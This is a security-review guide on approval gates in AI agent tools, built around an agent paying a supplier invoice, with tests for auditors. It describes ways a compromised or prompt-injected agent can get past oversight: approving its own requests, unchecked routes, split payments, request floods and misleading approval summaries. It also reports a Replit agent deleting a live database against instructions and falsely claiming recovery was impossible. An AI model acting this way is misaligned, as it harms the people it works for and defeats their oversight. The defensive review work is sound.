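# Security review of approval and integrity mechanisms in AI agent tools: what auditors should test

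## How an approved action travels through an agent tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so it requests an action by writing a *tool call*, which is text in an agreed format that names a function (send an email, delete a file, pay a supplier) and supplies its arguments. The program that runs the agent reads the call, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which produces another call or a final answer. Developers call this program a runtime, framework, harness or host.

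Paying the wrong account can do much more harm than reading the wrong file usually does, so many agent products have an *approval gate*, where a tool call stops until a person or an automated reviewer (the *approver*) allows or refuses it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of attacks on such gates, cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval at run time.

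UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* opens with an accident that happened without an approval gate. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit, working on a project for the software community SaaStr, ran a destructive change against a live database and wiped the records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. The user had repeatedly told it to change nothing, but that instruction was only text in the model's input, and the agent's credential worked on the production database as well as on the test copy. No person saw the command before it ran. The agent then reported that recovery was impossible, but the restore worked. A reviewer should therefore never rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

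### The protocol between an agent and its tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The protocol has three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the agent. A *server* offers tools, such as a payment function on an accounting server. The host creates a separate *client* to connect to each server. The host is also responsible for enforcing security policy and consent (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026), so an approval gate normally belongs there.

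A product can conform to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) without having an approval gate, so a reviewer cannot infer one from "supports MCP" on a data sheet. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before calling the server, and log tool use. The protocol also prescribes no particular way of involving the user.

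The July 2026 version also dropped protocol sessions. Each request now carries its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities, according to the release note (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The protocol therefore doesn't store approvals. The host or the server has to store them, and the reviewer has to find out where.

### Seven stages of one payment

Suppose an employee asks an agent to settle this month's invoices. The agent reads one of them and asks to pay supplier 17 the sum of 1,200 euros. The core of the tool call might look like this:

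```json
{"name": "pay_supplier",
 "arguments": {"supplier_id": 17, "amount": 1200, "currency": "EUR"}}
```

This is the *proposal*. It has no requester or time limit, so a well-designed host expands it into an *action descriptor*, a structured record of one proposed action with its tool, arguments, targets, requester and validity period. The descriptor is much more specific than the employee's request to "settle the invoices". Someone who approved only that goal would leave the agent to choose the supplier and the amount later.

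The next step is the *policy check*, in which code compares the descriptor with a set of rules and returns allow, deny or ask. UT Austin separates several checks that are easy to confuse: whether the request is well formed, whether supplier 17 exists, and whether this agent may request payments at all. Whether a human has accepted this exact payment matters only after these. In ASU, a reference gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built for their experiments, the default policy requires a fresh approval once a user's actions, excluding reads, exceed 200 dollars or five actions within ten minutes. The payment to supplier 17 would exceed the dollar limit by itself.

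If the result is "ask", the tool *displays* the action to the approver. The text may come from the agent or from a *trusted card*, an approval screen that code outside the agent's control builds from the descriptor. The approver then *answers* over some channel, for example by clicking on a phone, pressing a key in a terminal, or sending a message from another program.

*Storage* overlaps both of these stages. From when the gate stops the call until someone answers, which may be seconds or a weekend, the payment is a *pending action* and must be stored in memory, in a session file, in a database or on a vendor's server. Some of it may also pass between server and client, because an MCP server that needs more input can reply to a call with a string of saved state, which the client sends back when it retries. The tool also stores the answer. The approval record in the UT Austin lecture names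 the authenticated approver, identifies the exact action, and includes an issue time, an expiry 15 minutes later and a value that prevents reuse.

During *execution*, a component called the *executor* carries out the approved action. To pay supplier 17, it needs a credential for the bank. It may hold the credential itself or leave it with a *credential broker*, a component that uses secrets on the agent's behalf without handing them over. In ASU, the agent cannot choose the arguments at this point. It submits an approval identifier, and the gateway runs the descriptor the gateway stored earlier.

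The last stage is the *record*. A good record contains a *receipt* that someone else can check later and that links the approval to the bank's own transaction number. Ordinary tracing helps make that link. According to Model Context Protocol's (2026) post on the July release candidate, a single trace can now follow a tool call from the host through the server to whatever the server calls next. But the components write that trace themselves, so it helps operators find faults but is much less useful for catching a dishonest operator.

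Real products often merge these stages. In the agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues examined, the code that asks for approval runs inside the agent's process, where the agent can control the whole exchange.

### Who can write to each stage

Reviewers need a map of the tool that shows who can change the data at each stage. Kodathala and colleagues define the agent's reach as everything it controls: its memory, the tools it can invoke, every surface it reads or writes (including the chat with its user), the machine it runs on and any credential stored there. An approval gives no protection if the agent can produce it from within this reach. The researchers assume a fully hostile agent, and a review should do the same, because an agent can turn hostile through no fault of its maker. *Injected text*, meaning instructions that an outsider hides in an invoice or a web page, has no access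 of its own, but a model that follows it acts with all of the agent's access.

They assume that the gateway's machine, its database and the approver's phone can be trusted. A customer buying a product cannot assume this, so the table below adds other writers. A repository contributor is anyone whose changes to a shared code project reach the agent's machine, including changes to the settings and instruction files that agent tools load from the project. Another local process is any other program running under the same user account. The vendor makes the tool and may run part of it on its own servers as a *hosted service*. An insider works for the customer and has legitimate access.

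| Stage | Who may be able to write to it | What follows if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent, always; injected text, through the agent; a repository contributor, through instruction files | The request names the wrong supplier or amount. The later stages exist to catch this. |
| Policy check | A repository contributor, if the rules sit in the project; the agent or another local process, if it can edit the rules file; an insider who administers the rules; the vendor, through an update | The payment matches an "allow" rule and nobody sees it. |
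| Display | The agent, if it writes the text; injected text, through the agent; another local process that can draw on the screen; the vendor | The approver reads "1,200 euros to supplier 17" while the pending action contains something else. |
| Answer | The agent, if it can write to the reply channel; another local process that can send key presses or call the approval interface; an insider with the approver's login; the vendor, if replies pass through its servers | The tool receives a "yes" that no approver gave. |
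| Storage | The agent or another local process, if the pending action sits in a file it can edit; an insider with database access; the vendor, if it hosts the store | The approval stays in place while the supplier or amount under it changes. |
| Execution | Anyone who can call the function that resumes a paused run; a repository contributor, if the executor runs project scripts; an insider or the vendor, if either controls the executor | A different payment runs, or the same payment runs twice. |
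| Record | The agent, if the log is its own report; another local process or an insider with write access to the log; the vendor, if it keeps the log | The log shows 1,200 euros to supplier 17 whatever the bank did. |

The entries are possibilities, and a well-built tool removes many of them. Changes made after approval are more serious than a false proposal. An approver can still catch a false proposal, but nobody reviews the action after the approver answers, so a mechanical check is needed to stop a write to storage or execution. An approver may legitimately change the proposal before approving it, for example by lowering the amount to 1,000 euros.

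### What the cryptographic tools prove

Mechanical checks of this kind mostly use four tools, and product literature tends to promise too much for each of them.

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length output, the *digest*, such that finding two inputs with the same digest is infeasible. If the host computes a digest of the descriptor at approval and the executor computes it again before paying, equal digests show that the descriptor has not changed, provided that both start from the *canonical form*, the single agreed byte sequence for a descriptor. A digest does not show who made it, so an insider who raises the amount to 12,000 euros can compute a new digest and, if the old one is stored in the same database, replace it.

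A *message authentication code*, or MAC, is a short tag that software computes from the data and a secret key shared by the tag's creator and its checker. A valid tag shows that someone with the key produced it for exactly this data, but not which key holder did. If a vendor and its customer both hold the key, an auditor cannot tell from the tag which of them approved the action.

A *digital signature* solves that problem with two keys. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Kodathala and colleagues tested the difference with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol over any number of sessions. When they replaced the signature in their design with a MAC, four of the five main properties they compared still held, but proof to a third party failed.

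However, a signature shows only that a key signed certain data, not what the person holding the device saw. A passkey, a signing key that phones now hold for logging in to websites, signs a value without displaying it. When the researchers stopped assuming that the approval page is honest, Tamarin found the expected attack, in which the page shows one action but obtains a valid signature for another.

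A *nonce* is a value meant for one use, usually a random number. A nonce proves nothing by itself, but if it is part of the approved data, an executor that records used nonces can refuse a second attempt. This provides *single use*, meaning that one approval causes at most one execution, for as long as the executor keeps those records.

### Why European payment law is the model

Banks faced this problem before agent developers did. If a one-time code proves only that the customer is present, it can release any payment, including one that a thief has substituted for the customer's. Article 97 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive therefore requires authentication for remote electronic payments to link the transaction to a specific amount and payee.

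Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out a rule called *dynamic linking*. The payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both. The bank may accept only a code that matches the original amount and payee, and any change to either makes the code invalid. A code for 1,200 euros to supplier 17 does not work for 1,201 euros or for supplier 18. This is *binding*, the property that an approval can release only the exact action it was given for. Article 5 also protects the information on the payer's screen. Article 4 requires that the bank accept a code only once and that nobody can forge it, and Article 9 requires that a breach of one authentication element not compromise the others. Recital 4 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) allows any technology that meets the requirements,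 including one-time passwords and digital signatures.

Article 3 requires payment providers to document these measures and have them tested periodically by operationally independent auditors who know both IT security and payments.

A reviewer who copies the model word for word will miss things. It covers only the payee and the amount, which is nearly enough for a bank transfer but plainly too little for an email or a software deployment. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, 20% of attacks got through when the approval screen showed only those two fields, compared with 6% when it showed every argument. The approver was a program with assumed error rates, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the figures. For a batch of payments, Article 5 ties the code to the total and the list of payees. Read literally, this leaves open how the total is divided among them, so an agent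 tool that pays twenty suppliers at once should bind the approval to each supplier's amount.

The rule also may not apply to the running example, because Article 17 lets companies use dedicated corporate payment processes without this form of authentication if the authorities are satisfied that the security is at least equivalent. The position is firmer for consumers. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, writes that payments through agents in the EU remain under the existing rules, and expects disputes to depend on whether the user authorised the payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can show it. The Council adopted its text of a successor regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, but it is not yet law, as Berryman (2026) notes in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. In *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, Berryman (2026) reads the text to mean that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make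 cannot be exempted from authentication as a merchant-initiated payment.

### The five questions of a review

Carried over to agent tools in general, the payment rules and the seven stages give five questions:

1. Does the gate stop every consequential action?
2. Does the approver see the real action?
3. Is the approved action the one that runs?
4. Is it still right when it runs?
5. Can others check all this afterwards?

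Article 5 best covers what the payer sees and what the bank then executes. It doesn't cover whether the invoice is still unpaid when the money leaves, and there is little research on this for agents either. Kodathala and colleagues list seven properties that an approval should have, including independence from the agent, binding, single use and a record that outsiders can verify. The closest any of them comes to the fourth question is an expiry time. But a payment can go wrong well before the approval expires, for example if a colleague settles the same invoice by hand five minutes after the approval. This is called *stale state*, which means that facts that were true at review have changed before the action runs. In the UT Austin lecture's solution, the executor rechecks the stated facts just before acting. If any has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

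### Tests

These three come before any detailed testing, in a test environment with a mock bank.

1. Follow the payment through. Have the agent propose 1,200 euros to supplier 17, and write down for each of the seven stages which component handles the payment, where the data sits, and which supplier and amount it holds. The tool passes if the reviewer can fill in every stage and the supplier and amount agree throughout. A stage that nobody can locate is a finding.

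2. Try each writer. Take a harmless field, such as the payment reference, and try to change it at each stage from every position in the table that the reviewer can occupy: the agent's own tools, a branch of the repository, a second process under the same account, an administrator's login. The tool passes if a change to the proposal appears on the approver's screen, every later change either fails or causes the executor to refuse the payment, and any change to the record is detectable.

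3. Compare the record with the bank. Submit three copies of the payment under separate invoice numbers; approve the first, refuse the second and leave the third unanswered until it expires. Read the outcome from the mock bank's ledger and ignore the agent's report. The tool passes if the ledger shows exactly one payment, for the first invoice, and the tool's record accounts for all three requests. A payment on the unanswered request means that the gate does not *fail closed*, that is, refuse the action when a check cannot be completed.

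## Which actions the gate stops and who can answer it

An approval gate protects the invoice payment only if every route to the bank passes through it. In the running example, the agent can pay supplier 17 by calling `pay_supplier`, and the gate will probably stop that call. But the agent may also be able to run a script that contacts the bank directly, pass the job to a second agent, or schedule the script for tonight. It could also change supplier 17's account number in the supplier database and wait for somebody to pay the next invoice by hand. A reviewer who starts from the product's list of tools will miss most of these routes, so it is better to start from the effects that matter, such as money leaving the account or new code reaching production, and work backwards.

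### Listing the routes

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent can cause an effect and derives which routes a check can observe from each place where products usually put one. The table covers most of the routes for three of these places: a gateway between the host and remote tool servers, a check inside the host, and a monitor in the kernel (the core of the operating system).

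| Route | Gateway | Check inside the host | Kernel monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a remote tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server on the same machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tool that works only in the host's memory | No | Yes | No |
| Shell command or program that the host starts and waits for | No | Yes | Yes |
| File or network operation that a tool performs inside the host process | No | No | Yes |
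| Direct network connection from the agent's code | No | No | Yes |
| Local helper program that passes a request on | No | No | Yes |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Background process that outlives the call that started it | No | No | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler | No | No | Depends |
| Request from a tool server back to the host | No | No | Yes |

A sub-agent's calls pass through the gate if the sub-agent shares the host's tool-calling code or inherits the host's settings. A firewall can close the direct network route by blocking all outgoing traffic that bypasses the gateway, and a reviewer can count a blocked route as a pass. Adding a gateway to a host check gives more detail about calls the host already checks, but covers hardly any additional routes.

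Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 scripted actions over four of the routes, using a separate kernel sensor to record what happened. A host check combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions, which wrote files, started processes, opened connections or accessed credentials. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, covered seven of those eight and no tool calls. Together they would have covered 14 of the 15. However, a kernel monitor can detect a file path or network address but not a supplier or amount, so it is much better for blocking an action than for explaining it to an approver. Toyoda and colleagues derived the results for the other 11 routes from the designs. "Covered" means only that an action reached a check, which may still have made the wrong decision.

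Shell commands need extra care even where the table has a "yes". The host treats a command as one call, so an approver who allows a script allows everything the script does. Installing a package can also run the package's own scripts, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists package installation among the families of effects that each need a bypass test. Equivalent effects can also pass through tools with different checks, as *Metis* (2026) points out, so a vendor's coverage claim is useful only if it names the routes covered.

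Some products deliberately let certain actions through without approval. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agents Codex, GitHub Copilot's agent mode and sandboxed Claude Code ask for approval only when an operation would leave the *sandbox*, the restricted area where the agent works. This is reasonable if the sandbox contains nothing valuable, but if it contains a working bank credential, the agent can make payments without asking anyone.

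The list of consequential targets should also include the agent's own settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific workflow platform that lets agents freely edit files in the user's project folders but, by default, asks before they write anywhere else in the home directory. Without this check, an agent could edit its own configuration and give itself more permissions.

The gate also needs a way to determine which actions are risky. AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against using a language model for this if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because text hidden in an invoice could cause the model to classify the payment as harmless. The guidance allows a model's assessment as an extra input but has fixed rules make the final decision.

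### When a check cannot finish

A gate should fail closed, blocking the action, if no rule covers the tool, the gate crashes while evaluating a rule, the approver doesn't respond, or the gate loses its connection to the approval service. A gate that *fails open* lets the action run in these cases.

The same product can fail closed in one case and open in another. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which documents a beta feature of the software development platform, a persistent error in the rule service leaves the agent with no tools, but a tool with no rule at any level runs without asking for approval. The default rules require approval for tools that write or delete, so the gap presumably concerns tools that nobody has classified, and a new tool server could add several of these.

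Some checks deliberately fail open. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a study of rule-based checks on agents' tool calls, the original call still runs if a check hits an error, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate work. That is defensible on a benchmark, but if the call makes a payment, anyone who can crash the check can make the payment go through unchecked.

*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a governance layer that Shaw built. Oathpost can check a call in the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy, or in a *hook*, a small program that a coding agent runs before each tool call. All four checks use the same policy service. Shaw ran the service's own test cases and 1,360 generated ones through all four. The gateway, proxy and hook agreed with the check in the agent's code on every case they could carry, with one exception. When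 an argument contained an integer of 2^53 or more, the hook could not convert it to a standard format, treated the error as "input too large" and never consulted the policy service. The other three checks sent the call to the service, which denied it. With fail-closed settings, the hook refused the call but recorded no decision. With fail-open settings, it returned no verdict and only increased a counter.

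According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, when a hook returns no decision, the call is not approved but continues through the normal permission flow. Whether a payment runs therefore depends on what the product would have done without the hook. Oathpost fails open by default, even for roles that are supposed to enforce the policy.

A missing fact can also disable a rule. Shaw's policy service treats a list of permitted destinations as "not applicable" when a call arrives without a destination, and allows the call. An operator who installs such a list behind an MCP gateway that never supplies destinations gets no protection from it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification distinguishes failures in the policy, in the evidence and in the processing of the verdict, and a reviewer should trigger at least one of each.

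In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested outages over 17,810 calls through Oathpost's client library by crashing the database, killing the policy service and crashing the store that holds its counters. No call ran without a recorded "allow" if its role was set to enforce the policy and fail closed. A gate can therefore block unrecorded calls during these outages, at least in one system on one laptop, but an operator has to turn on those settings.

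Auditors should test overload the same way they test an outage. Each Oathpost worker accepts at most 64 decision requests at once and answers any beyond that with the same error code as a service that is down. If a role fails open, an agent that sends enough requests might get some of them through unchecked. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for faster governed agents, warns that retry code can also bypass the gate by falling back to a direct call after the gate stops responding. It recommends stopping the gate and then checking that no other worker can carry out the protected action. It also recommends trying a direct call with the agent's real credentials, because if that call works, the agent can bypass the gate.

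If an approver doesn't respond within a set time limit, AWS recommends escalating to another reviewer or using a safe fallback, which is usually to block the action.

### Who can give the answer

Even if every payment reaches the gate and every error stops the payment, the agent may still be able to give the approval itself. The MCP server backtrader-mcp, which is used to test trading strategies, accepts approvals only from a command that a person runs on the local machine. According to its *Security model* page, this separates the human from the agent only while the agent cannot run local commands. An agent with a shell could run the approval command that the server prints for its user.

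Stronger cryptography would not help here, because the agent would be using the genuine command and would get a genuine approval. The server already protects its approvals with a random 256-bit secret, expiry times and single-use nonces. The audit record contains the approver's operating-system identity, so if the agent runs under the employee's account, the record would name the employee. The page suggests requiring an administrator password or a separate operating-system account for the approval command, or moving approvals to a background service the agent can't reach. Coding agents usually have a shell, so a reviewer should assume the separation fails until somebody has made one of these changes.

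Running a command is only one way an agent can approve its own request. If approval requests arrive by email and the agent manages the approver's mailbox, it can read them and reply. It may also be able to use a browser in which the approver has left the approval page open, or a key file in its own home directory. Chat has a further weakness, because a display name is poor evidence of who sent a message. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study in which an outsider changed their Discord display name to the owner's and an agent then gave them administrative access. In another case from the study, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, and both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested it.

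Even a correct list of approvers can fail if only some routes consult it. Three advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can operate through chat services, show how:

- GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) describes a client that could send messages but had no right to approve commands. The direct approval interface refused it. The chat route accepted its approval, because OpenClaw handled the message through an internal client with more rights. GCVE's *GHSA-MQPW-46FH-299H* (2026) adds that this matters mainly where several clients have different permissions.
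- In OSV's *GHSA-98hh-7ghg-x6rq* (2026), text approvals in Discord ignored the list of approvers that the operator had configured. OSV gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10.
- GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (2026) reports that someone with the right to approve only shell commands could also approve plugin actions.

### Self-approval

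Companies have long separated the person who requests a payment from the person who releases it. An employee may reasonably approve a small payment that their own agent proposes, but if company rules require a second person, neither the employee nor any agent they control should count as that person. The action descriptor must therefore name the employee as the requester. If it names only the agent's service account, a rule that "the requester may not approve" won't stop the employee from approving the payment, because the requester and approver will have different names.

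Agents can approve their own work in ways that humans mostly can't. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) warns that separation turns into self-approval when agents can approve one another. Two agents with different names aren't independent if they have the same owner or the same injected text in their input. The server also has to enforce the rule against self-approval, because hiding the "approve" button doesn't stop requests that bypass the button. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing the documents that agents read, stops authors from publishing their own changes by enforcing the rule where the server changes a document's status.

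*ADR-133* (2026), a design record for agents in the TYPO3 content management system, addresses the risk that someone without administrator rights could release an administrator's action that they could not have run themselves. This is possible because an approved run uses the permissions of the person who started it. The record calls a gate that any approver can satisfy for any tool "a queue, not a gate". TYPO3 therefore checks the approver against the same rules as the action, and refuses deleted accounts and service accounts that try to release a write. Read-only actions are exempt, and anyone who may decide on a run may still reject it.

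### Enrolling the first approver

If approvals require a passkey, someone has to register each user's first one. In an attack that Kodathala and colleagues call *enrolment squatting*, an agent finds a user who has no passkey, registers its own under that user's name and approves its own requests. When they removed the assumption of safe enrolment from their formal model, the Tamarin prover found this attack, in which all the signatures are valid.

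In ASU, the reference gateway, enrolling the first passkey requires a one-time token that reaches the user outside the agent's channels. A token sent to a mailbox that the agent reads offers little protection. The reviewer should also test the procedure for a lost phone, because it repeats enrolment and often gets less attention.

### Standing grants

People tire of approving the same thing, so many products offer an "always allow" or "allow similar" button. This creates a standing grant, which covers later actions of a stated kind. AWS accepts standing grants for routine work but notes that the person then exercises judgment when giving the grant, not before each action. It recommends limiting each grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, making it auditable and revocable, and either excluding riskier operations or reconfirming them regularly. It rejects wildcard grants,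 which allow every future operation of a type whatever its parameters.

ASU has stricter rules. The gateway builds the grant from the action that the approver has just seen, and the approver's passkey signs the grant. Every argument keeps its approved value unless the grant explicitly allows it to vary, which is possible only for amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses are always fixed. Each grant also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a total cap, and works for one tool in one session.

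The total cap is easy to forget. Suppose the employee expects supplier 17's remaining invoices to come to 1,200 euros and allows payments of up to 500 euros each. A compromised agent could stay within that limit and still send the supplier 2,700 euros in six payments of 450 euros. With a total cap of 1,200 euros, the gate would stop the third payment because it would bring the total from 900 to 1,350 euros.

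A running total can miss payments. If each session has its own total, two sessions can pay 900 euros each. If the agent submits the second and third 450-euro payments at the same moment, both checks may read a total of 450, calculate 900 and pass, and the sum is again 1,350 euros. The executor should reserve each amount before it pays, in a single step that no other payment can interrupt.

Kodathala and colleagues found a related weakness in the sample code of the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for agent purchases. The code applies the budget to total spending only if the developer using it stores earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each under the budget both pass, even if their total exceeds it.

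Splitting an action into smaller ones can also avoid approval where nobody has given a grant, because many policies require approval only above a threshold. In the ASU experiments, an agent trying to move $500 in ten payments of $50 succeeded every time without a cumulative limit and never with one. Once its limit is crossed, ASU requires fresh approval, which no grant can replace. But an agent that stays at the limit of $200 per ten minutes could still move $28,800 in a day, so a limit over a short period needs to be combined with one over a longer period.

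When Oathpost loses the store that holds the counters, it makes decisions as if every counter were zero, unless the role both enforces the policy and fails closed. Someone could therefore remove the limits on other roles by causing an outage of that store.

### Floods of requests

An agent that cannot answer the gate can still ask repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues measured this in October 2026, in the same experiments as the split payments. They used several versions of ASU, each lacking a particular protection, and ran 27,108 trials in which a fully compromised agent followed a script. They judged success by a mock ledger. The study had no human subjects, and the approvers in these trials were programs. One compared every detail, one missed each kind of discrepancy with an assumed probability, and others simulated approvers who were careless, tired or too trusting of the agent's description.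 In a separate experiment, 15 language models acted as approvers.

In the flooding scenario, the agent sent up to 30 different harmful requests in one session to the approver that misses some discrepancies. Without limits, the approver accepted at least one in every trial. ASU's limits allow one open request per session and six calls a minute, merge identical requests, and lock the agent out after three refusals. With these limits, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials, depending on the settings.

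Limits on repeated requests reduce the risk of a wrong approval, but they cannot replace an approver who reads the request. If an approver wrongly accepts one bad request in five, the chance that at least one gets through is 49% for three requests (1 − 0.8³) and 99.9% for 30. A lockout after three refusals blocks the last 27 requests but not the first three. These figures depend on an assumed error rate, so they do not predict how often people would give in.

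Most developers do not get even these limits by default. Kodathala and colleagues could measure flooding in seven of the agent runtimes they audited, and none of the seven limited requests within a run. In the five with a built-in pause, a single model turn produced 20 open requests. A company can add its own limits around such a runtime, so the reviewer has to test the finished product.

Requesting approval less often is only a partial solution. In a simulation with approvers who tire, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gate required approval for everything and 31% when it required approval only for amounts and new payees. Actions that no longer needed approval accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumptions about fatigue, so the result mainly shows that which actions need approval matters more than the number of requests.

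### What a second device is for

Kodathala and colleagues found that moving approval to a phone, an obvious-looking defense against an agent that can reach the approval command, rarely changed the outcome in their tests. They compared ASU's phone approval with a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own machine, without a phone or a signature. The two versions had the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of attack and simulated approver. The other three involved standing grants, which only the phone version offered. The grant option helped the approver that misses some discrepancies but hurt the careless one, because a single bad approval then covered later actions too.

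The experiment could hardly have come out differently, because the researchers compromised the agent but never the machine's display, which made the local card as trustworthy as the phone by design. They acknowledge this and call the result negative. It shows that a phone adds little when the local screen and the local answer are safe, but not what happens when they are unsafe, which is the situation backtrader-mcp's security page describes.

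The phone still has two uses. It keeps the decision out of reach of code that has taken over the agent's machine, and it holds a key whose signature an outsider can check later. The first use is a good reason to pay for the phone if a company's agents have shell access to the approver's laptop. If a separate, locked-down service already shows the approval card and receives the answer, the case for the phone is weaker and depends mostly on whether anyone will need the signature.

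### Tests

Reviewers should use the mock bank for every test and read the results from its ledger. Toyoda and colleagues begin each run with an action that the policy must deny, and continue only if the control refuses it and records the refusal. Reviewers should do the same, because a gate that is still starting up can look the same as a faulty one.

1. **Routes.** For each row of the table that applies, have the agent attempt a one-euro payment to a test supplier. Include a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a direct call with the agent's own credentials. The product passes if every attempt either waits at the gate or fails because something else blocks it.

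2. **Unknown tools and errors.** Add a tool that no rule mentions. Then send known tools unexpected arguments, extreme but valid numbers and calls with no destination, and make one policy rule raise an error. The product passes if it refuses each call or asks an approver, and records the outcome. A tool that runs because nobody classified it is a finding.

3. **Outages.** Stop the approval service, freeze it, cut its network connection and overload it, one at a time, while the agent keeps retrying. The product passes if the ledger stays empty in every case, as it must when an approver never answers.

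4. **Answers from the agent.** Working only with the agent's account and tools, try to approve a pending payment through every command, interface, chat, mailbox and open browser session within reach, and look for readable keys. The product passes if every attempt fails and leaves a record.

5. **Eligible approvers.** Try to approve as the requester, as a second agent with the same owner, as an approver for another kind of action, as someone who could not make the payment themselves, and from a disabled account. Use the server's interface as well as the screen. The product passes if it refuses everyone whom the company's written rules exclude, on every route.

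6. **Enrolment.** Create a user with no registered device and try to enrol one from the agent's position. Repeat this with the lost-device procedure. The product passes if enrolment needs something that the agent can neither read nor request.

7. **Grants.** Give a grant for supplier 17 and change one argument at a time. Then send payments that are each within the limit but exceed the total: one after another, at the same moment, from two sessions, and with the counter store switched off. The product passes if fixed arguments stay fixed and the ledger never exceeds the intended total without a fresh approval. Revoke the grant at the end and confirm that the next payment waits.

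8. **Floods.** Have the agent submit 30 different payments in one turn, then refuse them one by one. The product passes if the number of open requests stays within a documented limit, repeated refusals lock the agent out, and a new session does not reset the lock. A pass means that the agent gets fewer chances, and says nothing about how carefully the approver uses them.

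## What the approver sees and how well they judge it

Suppose the gate has stopped the payment to supplier 17 and only the right person can release it. That person decides from a screen, often within seconds, and may have no other view of what the agent is about to do. Security engineers have a rule for such screens called *what you see is what you sign*, which means the signer must see exactly what the signature covers. The rule fails if whoever controls the display gains from a mismatch. In many agent products, the agent controls the display because the request appears in its chat or terminal, in words it wrote.

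A hostile web page can cause the mismatch even if the agent's maker is honest. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) explains that a browser agent learns what a button does partly from its label, and whoever runs the page writes the label. The page can therefore supply both the harmful action and the innocent description that the agent repeats to its user. The security company Checkmarx reported this kind of attack in 2025 as "Lies-in-the-Loop". In another version, the attacker pads the request with harmless text until the dangerous part is out of view.

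### Summary, partial display or trusted card

Kodathala and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an outside address and describes the email correctly except for the copy. An approver who reads only this description can't see the problem, and all 15 language models that acted as approvers let the email through. When the same models saw a trusted card with both recipients in its title, all 15 refused.

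A partial display, with only the payee and the amount, doesn't depend on the agent's honesty but hides everything else.

A trusted card shows the whole descriptor. For the invoice, it might look like this:

```text
PAY 1,200.00 EUR to supplier 17 ("Example Tools Ltd"), account ending 4417
Warning: first payment to this account
Arguments (names chosen by the agent)
  arg.supplier_id: 17 [number]
  arg.amount: 1200 [number]
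  arg.currency: "EUR" [text]
Agent's explanation (not checked): "Pays the March invoice."
```

The company name and account number come from the supplier database. The warning would help if an agent had changed the account number there. The card can show the account only if the descriptor includes it, so a reviewer should check that the descriptor contains the destination the bank will use.

Kodathala and colleagues compared these displays on 609 task pairs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. Each pair combined an ordinary task with an injected one, and the agent requested the injected action while claiming to do the user's task. The approvers were two programs. One compared the screen with the user's task, and the other treated the agent's text as true whenever the screen showed any. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

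| Display | Approver who compares | Approver who believes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written summary | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The full card was useless to an approver who read only the explanation, and the partial display did better only because it had no explanation. Designers should therefore leave the explanation out, or at least collapse it and mark it as unchecked. The 3% that remained for the careful approver were actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

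Irshad and colleagues built a similar card for browser agents. Their code reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit, not from the page's labels. It also tracks whether those values came from the user's instruction or from the page. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where a web page can't draw, and the action doesn't run unless the user approves it. In 24 test scenarios with several language models as the agent, attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without this defense and never with it. The agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks. The approver was again a program, so the result shows that the card contains the necessary information, but not whether a person would use it.

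### What a card must get right

Most of the attacks that worked on real designs in Kodathala and colleagues' tests exploited the display. Five rules cover these weaknesses.

The approval card must show every target, meaning anything the action reaches, such as a payee, a mail recipient, a file or a web address. ASU treats every argument of these kinds as a target and lists them all in the card's title, so a blind-copy recipient is as prominent as the main one. The card should also show each target's actual destination. Wiz Research found coding agents whose approval request showed one file while a symbolic link (a file that points to another) led elsewhere.

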